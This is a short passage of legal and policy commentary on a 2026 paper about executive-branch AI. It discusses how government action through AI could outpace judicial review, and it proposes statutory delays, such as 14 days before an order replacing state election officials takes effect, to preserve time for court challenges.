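In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) are also concerned about speed, because a government that acts through AI could finish an unlawful operation before a judge has time to block it. They ask whether government AI could comply with court orders automatically, whether Congress should approve each system for particular functions, and when the friction of human bureaucracy is essential to liberty. For decisions that change who controls the checks, a legislature could restore some of that friction by requiring a delay. If an order to replace a state's election officials took effect only after 14 days, a court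 would have time to hear a challenge while the old officials were still in their posts.
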